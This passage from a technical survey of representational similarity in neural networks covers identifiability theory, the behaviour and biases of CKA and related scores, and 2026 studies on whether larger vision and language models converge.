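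But Ziyin and Chuang list six ways the match can break. One is that each network's data contains features the other's lacks. Another is a change in how the labels are encoded. A third is weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, which *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) also identifies as a cause of mismatched representations. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result that small weights lead to a single kernel, because the two results concern different cases. With weight decay, networks trained on identical inputs agree, but if a network receives the inputs in another form, its representation depends on that form. This matters for the Platonic hypothesis, since photographs and captions are very different forms of input. Developers usually train large language models with weight decay and a variant of Adam, a combination that neither proof covers.

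### What identical predictions guarantee

For some networks, behaviour determines much more about their representations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that give each input x a vector f(x) and each possible answer y a vector g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Most language models have this form, where f(x) is the last hidden state before the output and g(y) is the vector of output weights for the token y.

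Suppose two such models, one with f and g and the other with f′ and g′, assign exactly the same probabilities. Then the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "wolf" is the same in both, and taking logarithms gives

(g(dog) − g(wolf)) · f(x) = (g′(dog) − g′(wolf)) · f′(x).

If the vectors have M numbers, M pairs of tokens give M equations of this kind. We can write them together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors. If L and L′ are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

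Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 possible answers, so a classifier with ten classes can meet it only if its last layer has nine numbers or fewer. Language models usually have more than enough possible answers. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its hidden states have only around a thousand numbers. The condition also excludes cases like the hidden snow. When it holds, every direction in f(x) affects the probability of some token, so a model can't record anything in f(x) without changing its predictions.

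This result is the best theoretical support for translation so far, but it holds only under strict conditions. The two models must agree exactly on every input, have vectors of the same length and choose from the same list of tokens, though they may differ in architecture. The result covers only the last hidden layer, and the linear map it guarantees need not be a rotation, so the two models may still arrange their inputs differently.

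### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025) asked whether near agreement is enough to make their representations similar. They measured agreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two models' probabilities, with each answer weighted by the probability the first model gives it. They proved that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

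In their construction, roughly, the vectors for photographs of dogs lie next to those for wolves in one model and next to those for cars in the other. Given a photograph of a dog, both models assign nearly all the probability to "dog", and they differ only in whether the tiny remainder goes mostly to "wolf" or to "car". Lengthening the token vectors shrinks this remainder further but does not change the hidden vectors. In a numerical example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the token vectors grew longer, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly, never rose above 0.001.

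The same can happen to two models that both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss. Nielsen and colleagues found a milder example in ordinary training, with two image classifiers whose last layers had only two dimensions. One put trucks between cars and ships, and the other put them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This only partly supports the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was above 1, so their predictions were not close, and because a class has room for only a few neighbours in two dimensions. In another experiment, networks with wider layers had more similar representations, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

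A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares models by their logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities. Comparing logits gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones. If two models' logits are close enough, one model's representations must be close to a linear transformation of the other's. A small KL divergence also implies close logits in principle, but the bound is multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any answer. If τ is one in 100,000, the factor is about 53 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

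They tested this with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified synthetic images of birds into 33 classes, and its training also included attributes such as crest colour. Some students learned to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions and others to match its logits. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the attributes from each network.

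| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Probe accuracy on attributes | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give the probe an accuracy of 0.03. The KL student named the birds slightly better than its teacher, but the probe could barely read the attributes from its representation. Translating the teacher's probe with an affine map would not have helped, because the result is just another linear probe. The representations had only ten numbers, and the teacher had learned the attributes from labels that its students never saw. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models. They point out that other researchers find linearly related representations in networks trained with the standard loss, so something beyond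 closeness of predictions must be producing the similarity.

Earlier layers need a different argument, because non-linear layers separate them from the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that training fixes the network's outputs and that the later layers barely distort small distances. If those layers stretch or shrink such distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two trained copies of the earlier layer differ only by a rotation and a shift, up to an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²), which is zero when L is 0. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, though some common training techniques push networks towards it. The condition suits networks that must reconstruct their inputs better than it suits classifiers, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every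 dog has to shrink the distances between its representations of different dogs.

### What a shared geometry is about

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish learning the same representation in every training run, up to a simple map, from learning one that matches the hidden factors behind the data. The second requires a further assumption about how the world generates the data. Philosophical replies to the Platonic hypothesis similarly argue that even a perfect match between two networks would not settle what their vectors represent.

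*Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics of Huh and colleagues is purely relational, because the kernel and the PMI table record only how observations relate to one another. The paper adopts a view from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, on which networks converge on how people currently use words and images, and that use changes over time.

In the animal example, swapping dog and wolf in network A's table leaves every inner product unchanged, so we can't tell from the kernel which of the two vectors stands for dogs. A natural reply is that such symmetries become rare with more concepts. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched the ten CIFAR-10 categories to words using only the relations within each model. They classified 51.1% of images correctly, where chance would give 10%, so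 relations carry a good deal of information about which vector is which. This answers the worry about matching vectors but does not show that the shared structure reflects reality rather than human practice. Comparing models trained on text from different periods might help to distinguish the two.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different problem, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in a network is active whenever the network receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives one of a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that its response to the horse is a mistake. But the correlation fits equally well if the state represents "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case there is no mistake. Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network doesn't show which interpretation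 is correct, since both networks may make the same error or use the same wrong cue.

Some replies tie content to function. In Nicholas Shea's version, a state's content depends on how it contributes to the system's success, and learning or design can establish that role without biological evolution. Landau and Keren conclude that we need to study how later parts of a network use a state. So a translated vector may be mapped to the right place in the receiving network and still not have the same content there.

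Landau and Keren also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as a practical case of Fodor's problem. That paper found that similarity scores can rise with network size alone, and it corrects for this statistical bias. The comparison is loose, because even an unbiased score would leave Fodor's problem unsolved.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure but deny that it reflects the fundamental nature of reality. They note that words and pictures of dragons occupy similar places in different models, yet there are no dragons. Some descriptions also depend on us. Warming from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius doubles the number on that scale, but not in Fahrenheit, where it rises from 41 to 50. These are good objections to the claim that networks discover the basic categories of the world. They are weaker against the claim that networks share a statistical model, because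 stories and pictures about dragons do exist and have statistics. Landau and Keren acknowledge this more modest reading.

Ramidi and Scharp also give the convergence side some support. People who describe a hike write "mountain" near "trail" because mountains and trails occur together, so patterns in the world cause patterns in text. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a representation can get its meaning from such patterns if the world causes them in the right way. But Fodor's problem is how to say which causes are the right ones, so their proposal still needs to explain how a representation can be wrong.

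### What this view predicts about translation

If behaviour only partly determines representations, a translation should work best on the task used to fit it and worse on anything the task didn't test. A map fitted to reproduce another network's answers needs to preserve only the information those answers depend on. For example, it could translate "dog" perfectly but lose the colour of a bird's crest. Probes for properties that hardly affect the output should fail first, even when the two networks are equally accurate. Translation should also get harder when the networks differ in their training data, labels or weight decay, and it may work in only one direction.

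Two networks might work when stitched together even if one recognizes wolves by their muzzles and the other by the snow around them. A map fitted on pictures of wolves in snow can turn the first network's muzzle signal into the second's snow signal. The mismatch would show only in pictures where one cue appears without the other, such as a wolf on grass.

Supporters of convergence can cite Balestriero and LeCun's captioner, whose rotation still worked on a new collection of photographs. This counts against the strongest form of the prediction, that maps fail as soon as the inputs change. But both collections are mostly everyday scenes, in which the same cues tend to occur together. Photographs chosen to separate those cues would be a harder test.

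## What similarity scores such as CKA can and cannot show

To decide between these two views, researchers need to measure how similar two networks' representations are. Similarity scores are quick to compute, so they are often the first evidence about a pair of networks. But every score leaves out some differences by design, and it may give others much more or less weight than its user expects.

### How CKA works

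Let the rows of X and Y be the vectors that networks A and B, respectively, produce for the same n inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing X and Y with CKA, which takes four steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each network's average vector from all its vectors.
2. For each network, fill in a table with the inner product of every pair of inputs. These are the kernels XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Both have n rows and n columns, even if the two networks' vectors differ in length.
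3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the size of each table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The result is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no direction in one network's vectors correlates with any direction in the other's. An equivalent formula avoids the large tables:

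CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix as in step 4. This is the usual, linear version. Another version replaces the inner product with a function that gives close pairs more weight, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most experiments.

CKA stays the same if a network's vectors are rotated, scaled uniformly or all shifted by the same amount. Rotation preserves their inner products, the scale factor cancels in step 4, and centring removes the shift. Stretching one axis does change CKA. Adding the same steering vector to every hidden state is a constant shift, so CKA between the original and steered states at that layer is exactly 1, even though the model may behave very differently.

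In the animal example, the quarter turn also scores 1. The version of B that kept only A's first coordinate scores almost as high, even though it gives dog and wolf the same value. After centring, XᵀX has 2.64 and 0.72 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and YᵀY is 2.64, so the score is 2.64² / (√(2.64² + 0.72²) × 2.64), or about 0.96.

The score is so high because linear CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks, as Kornblith and colleagues show, so large variances count disproportionately. The coordinate that separates dog from wolf has 21% of A's variance but contributes only 7% of ‖XᵀX‖². The effect can be much stronger. Suppose a network's vectors have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.1 in an eleventh, and only the eleventh encodes the colour of a bird's crest. Deleting that direction removes the information about colour, but the CKA between the original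 and edited vectors is still 0.9995.

Small changes spread over many directions are also hard to detect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model's hidden states with and without a system prompt. It proves that when a change is small, the drop in the score is at most proportional to the square of the change's size, so halving the change cuts the maximum drop to a quarter.

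### Other scores in common use

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each network such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's representations doesn't change the result, so CCA would give a perfect score when comparing network A with the stretched version in which dog's nearest neighbour changed from cat to wolf. CCA also becomes useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, for the reason given in the first section.

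Two variants of CCA are meant to be less sensitive to noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the lowest-variance directions before applying CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations along directions that account for more of the representation.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with each other and with networks. Like CKA, it builds a table for each network that compares the network's representations of different inputs. RSA's tables usually contain distances or correlations, and its score is the correlation between the two tables. Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains between matched vectors after the best rotation.

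| Score | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Tables of inner products | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| CCA | Best-correlated directions | Any invertible affine map |
| SVCCA | The same, without low-variance directions | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | The same, weighted by importance | Shift, uniform scaling (a rotation can alter the weights) |
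| RSA with distances and rank correlation | Tables of distances | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and normalising | Matched vectors | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| Neighbour overlap | Lists of nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps the lists the same |

Two researchers may also use different versions of one score. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that uniform scaling does not change a table of cosines, while shifts do not change a table of distances. It measures neighbours with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. If two lists of ten neighbours share five, neighbour overlap is 0.5 but Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

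### The layer-matching test

CKA became standard largely because of one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network on CIFAR10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score, which should be the one at the same depth. They ran a similar test on the 12 encoder sublayers of ten transformers that translate English into German.

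| Score | Right layer, image networks | Right layer, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6% | 95.2% |

In the image networks, guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time, so PWCCA and CCA did no better than chance. CKA's advantage over them didn't extend consistently to the transformers. Both CCA and PWCCA beat linear CKA on the vectors that pass from one sublayer to the next, which are shown in the last column, but linear CKA did best at another point inside each sublayer, with 95.6%. Since most work on translating hidden states uses transformers, the result for image networks is a weak reason to prefer CKA for that work.

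The test also shows only which layer is most similar, not whether the two layers are similar enough to exchange. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the last hidden layer of the image networks, two copies shared only about ten directions, matching the number of classes. Two layers can match well on these ten directions and differ on all the others.

*Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats each of CKA's tables as a graph that links every input to every other. Keeping only each input's strongest links made some non-linear versions of CKA considerably better at matching layers. This supports Huh and colleagues' point that the exact distances between unrelated inputs may not matter.

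### Whether the scores track behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They deleted directions one by one from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, starting with those of least variance. To measure how much information remained, they trained a probe to classify sentences as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the original and reduced layers scored as less similar than two copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

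The researchers had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA could detect the change. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change after they had deleted about 85% of the directions, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA after only about 55%, with the probe at 75%. But PWCCA did badly on the opposite requirement, because differences between random starts affected its scores more than differences in depth. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT copies as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

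Another test used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Ding and colleagues compared each copy's representations of ordinary sentences with those of the best copy. The rank correlation between differences in representation and differences in accuracy on the sentences designed to catch such reliance was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. The representations of ordinary sentences therefore contained some sign of which copies relied on shared words.

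This did not hold in harder cases. When the copies also differed in their original training, no score had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two other sets of difficult sentences. For image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations were 0.06 or lower. Procrustes distance was the most consistent score overall, but no score could reliably predict how a network would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

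### Changing the score without changing the answers

A researcher can also change the CKA score while the network's answers stay almost the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a set of vectors with a copy in which some of the points had been moved, and proved that CKA approaches a fixed limit as the distance of the move grows, whatever the direction. In the animal example, moving dog alone further away lowers the score from 1 towards about 0.25. With one outlier among thousands of inputs, the limit is close to zero, though the outlier has to be very far away for the score to get near it.

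Such a move may not affect the next layer at all, since that layer is affected only by changes in certain directions. Davari and colleagues took an image network's vectors for 10,000 photographs and moved all the vectors for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered vectors fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy.

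They also retrained a network to reach chosen CKA values between its own layers while imitating its original outputs. The original had 85.9% accuracy, a version with high CKA between all its layers had 85.5%, and one with low CKA between them had 85.4%. They could make the chart of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy at or above 85.3%. Like the elephants that Braun and colleagues drew with hidden vectors, these networks show what is possible rather than what ordinary training produces. Davari and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend using several scores rather than abandoning CKA. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when the person who reports it did not control how the network was trained.

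Low scores can also arise without any manipulation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two networks that represent the same information in k dimensions, where one network also carries a lot of noise. For P inputs, their CKA can fall to roughly √(k/P), which is 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs. A linear map that discards the noise could still translate the noisy network's representations into the clean one's.

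### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two pictures of snowy fields have similar pixels, so the first layer of almost any network will give them similar vectors. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that such similarity between inputs can make unrelated networks look nearly identical. They made two random networks, each by adding different random noise to all the weights of a trained image network. For 20 photographs, CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the first layers of the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs.

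They corrected for this by making a third table, of similarities between the raw images, and subtracting from each network's table the part that the third could predict. CKA between the remainders was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. These figures come from only twenty images, but a larger experiment also favoured the correction. It compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 trained on CIFAR10, and tested whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every pair did with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how Cui and colleagues had made the random networks. In the last two blocks, no pair did with either version.

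The uncorrected score of 0.99 reflects a real similarity. The two random networks arrange the photographs in similar ways, and a simple map might well translate between them. But the similarity comes from the photographs, so it is not evidence that networks learn the same things. Showing that requires comparing the score of trained networks with that of untrained networks on the same inputs.

### Scores for unrelated representations

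CKA is above zero even for pure noise. Suppose every number in X and Y is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and both networks have d dimensions. Each entry of YᵀX is then a sum of n products that are negative as often as positive. Its average is 0 but its square averages n, and there are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about nd². A similar count gives about nd(n + d + 1) for both ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖². Ignoring the small effect of centring, this leaves

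CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d + 1)] = d / (n + d + 1).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score 0.11 at 128 dimensions, 0.43 at 768 and 0.80 at 4,096, a common width for language models. With 10,000 inputs, the score at 4,096 dimensions would still be 0.29. Real networks concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than they have neurons, so these figures are close to a worst case for each width. Even so, wider networks can appear more alike just because they are wider, which matters for the dispute about whether larger models are converging.

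Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how easily CKA can mislead. They compared image networks with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. CKA suggested a clear similarity, but the score was nearly as high after they shuffled the scans so that the network's vector for each picture was paired with the scan for a different picture.

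Most of the bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals raise the score even when the data are unrelated. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. It averages about zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it was near zero for random matrices and shuffled scans, but positive for correctly matched scans from early visual areas. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same correction to compute CKA in small batches, which saves memory. Published scores do not always include this correction, so the first thing to check about a high CKA is how many inputs were used to compute it.

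Neighbour overlap has much less of this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be on the second network's list of k neighbours. The overlap expected by chance is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in Huh and colleagues' experiments. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that this formula holds at any width, and finds that Procrustes distance, like CKA, has a baseline that depends on width.

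Scores based on close neighbours depend more on which inputs the researcher chooses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image networks stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasised very close pairs needed 30,000.

### What a high score supports

A CKA of exactly 1 would be strong evidence that one network's representations can be translated into another's. The two networks' tables of similarities between inputs would be proportional, so rotating, rescaling and shifting one network's vectors would turn them into the other's. On the inputs tested, the translated vectors would give the same answers as the other network's own vectors and have the same effect when inserted into that network. But separately trained networks don't score exactly 1, and a score of 0.96 was compatible with completely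 losing the difference between dogs and wolves.

A high score is therefore direct evidence about only one of the five things a translation may preserve, the arrangement of inputs. It mostly reflects the broad arrangement, such as the separation of animals from vehicles. The evidence is convincing if the score is debiased, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and untrained networks, and supported by neighbour overlap or Procrustes distance.

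Checking whether a translation preserves the task score and the individual answers requires a stitching test on new inputs. CKA does not produce a vector to insert, so the effect of inserting a translated vector must also be tested directly. To test which cues the networks use, the new inputs must separate cues that usually appear together. For example, photographs of wolves on grass separate the animal from a snowy background.

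A low score does not rule out translation either. If we multiply A's second coordinate by ten, the result has a CKA of 0.30 with the original, but dividing that coordinate by ten recovers every vector exactly.

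## Whether larger models are growing more alike

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. Only this trend would give us reason to expect easier translation between future models, and two networks can be fairly similar without it. Huh and colleagues found such a trend in the neighbour overlap between language and vision models, but they used only about a thousand captioned pictures and language models that are now old. In 2026 several groups repeated the test with other scores, more pictures and newer models, and reached conflicting conclusions.

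### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Larger models have wider layers, and the CKA of unrelated representations rises with width. Larger models also have more layers. Huh and colleagues kept the best match over all pairs of layers, so deeper models had more chances of a high score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs, while a language model with 80 layers and the same vision model give 1,920.

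Their remedy, permutation calibration, measures how high the score would be if the pictures and captions had nothing to do with each other.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions among the photographs, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. Pool the results with the real score and find the threshold τ that 95% of them do not exceed.
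4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, or zero if s is below τ.

A real score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling changes only which picture goes with which caption and leaves each model's set of vectors the same, so unrelated models should score about zero whatever their size. Gröger and colleagues checked this with random numbers in place of real layers. The highest raw CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, but the calibrated score did not.

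They then reran Huh and colleagues' comparison on the same 1,024 captioned images, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
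| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. The models therefore seemed to agree increasingly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues present it as a refinement. They report little evidence of global convergence but do not claim to have ruled it out, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves some room for it.

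The results for video were similar. Calibrated CKA between video models and language models showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap showed a trend, but only for the two larger sizes of video model.

### More pictures and closer neighbours

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the neighbours in these experiments were close enough to count as local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures is about 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only a dozen vehicles, both models will pick vehicles as the neighbours of a car, because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can pick another car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours don't match even though both choices are reasonable.

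To test this, Koepke and colleagues looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in much larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million, the ten-neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models of the same modality still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so two models can agree even when there are millions of candidates. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same at every size.

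Likewise, with a million pictures, stronger language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2 than weaker ones did on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories. In their view, stronger language models group things more like vision models do, but there is no evidence of convergence in the details.

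They also tested whether newer models continued the trend. They scored 55 language models and selected those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. When they measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. But the line explained 30% of the variation when they measured capability by common-sense sentence completion, and 49% when they measured it by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text.

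The captions may be partly responsible, because those from Wikipedia are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several sets of captions. They correlated the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with their neighbour overlap with DINOv3.

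| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions of web images (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long descriptions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Calibration left the 0.66 unchanged. The shortened descriptions did almost as well as the full ones, so Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and informative rather than long. But with only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance. They looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result addresses the claim about newer models but not the collapse in large collections. Overlap also did not correlate significantly with accuracy in school mathematics, although Huh and colleagues had found such a link in older models.

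Captions and pictures don't usually come in one-to-one pairs. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each caption, and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. As they added images or captions, the overlap fell. This is partly because of how overlap is measured. If 12 images share one caption, an image's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other 11, while the caption's nearest neighbours must be captions of something else. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop doesn't prove that the models disagree, but it does show how much the original scores depended on one-to-one pairs, which Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes.

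To test whether fuller descriptions would close the gap, the researchers had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models. Measured by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, it reached only 51 to 58%. Agreement stopped improving once captions were 100 to 250 words long, so missing detail in the text can't be the whole explanation for the gap.

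The difference between the two scores fits the idea that the models share a broad layout. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Their results within single ImageNet classes fit this idea less well. There, RSA between vision and language reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than for the whole collection. So the models also share some finer structure, at least when rich captions describe it.

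### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap with CKA and concluded that local structure converges and global structure doesn't. But the two scores differ in more than scale, because neighbour overlap only records which inputs are neighbours, while CKA depends on the actual similarity values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two differences by testing relations and distances at both the local and global scales.

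For global relations, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. In the animal example, the tree links cat to dog, cat to wolf, and car to either dog or wolf, since car is equally far from both. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that two models' trees have in common, regardless of length.

On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, just as neighbour overlap did, and calibration didn't remove the trend. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The researchers then made both scores stricter by giving less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the models. A setting called τ (not the threshold used in calibration) controls the strictness. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, after allowing for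 overall scale, it keeps 91% of its credit at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the fall alone is weak evidence. More importantly, the rise in scores with model size also flattened at both scales. You et al. conclude from this that the models are converging much more on relations than on distances, and that the split between local and global matters less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

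The result for distances agrees with that of Gröger and colleagues. The claim about global relations is new, and it depends on whether a spanning tree measures something global.

### Why the studies disagree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the conflict comes from testing for different degrees of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Here are the main criteria, from strongest to weakest.

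| What two networks agree on | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Every distance | Predicted by Huh and colleagues for ideal networks |
| Every distance, apart from overall scale | Equivalent to a CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Would be enough for identical neighbours and trees |
| The order of distances from each input | Would be enough for identical neighbours |
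| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Equivalent to a neighbour overlap of 1 |

The spanning tree does not fit into this list. The order of all distances determines it, but two networks can have the same tree without having the same neighbours, or vice versa.

The Platonic hypothesis is therefore about the criteria at the top of the table, but the evidence for it comes mainly from those at the bottom. The table's order applies only to perfect agreement, so a high score on a strong criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on a weaker one. For example, a CKA of 0.96 was compatible with confusing dog and wolf.

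#### Calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the highest score over all layers. The CKA expected by chance varies by layer. For m inputs it is √(D₁D₂)/(m − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which each layer's variance is spread. The calibration threshold therefore depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best.

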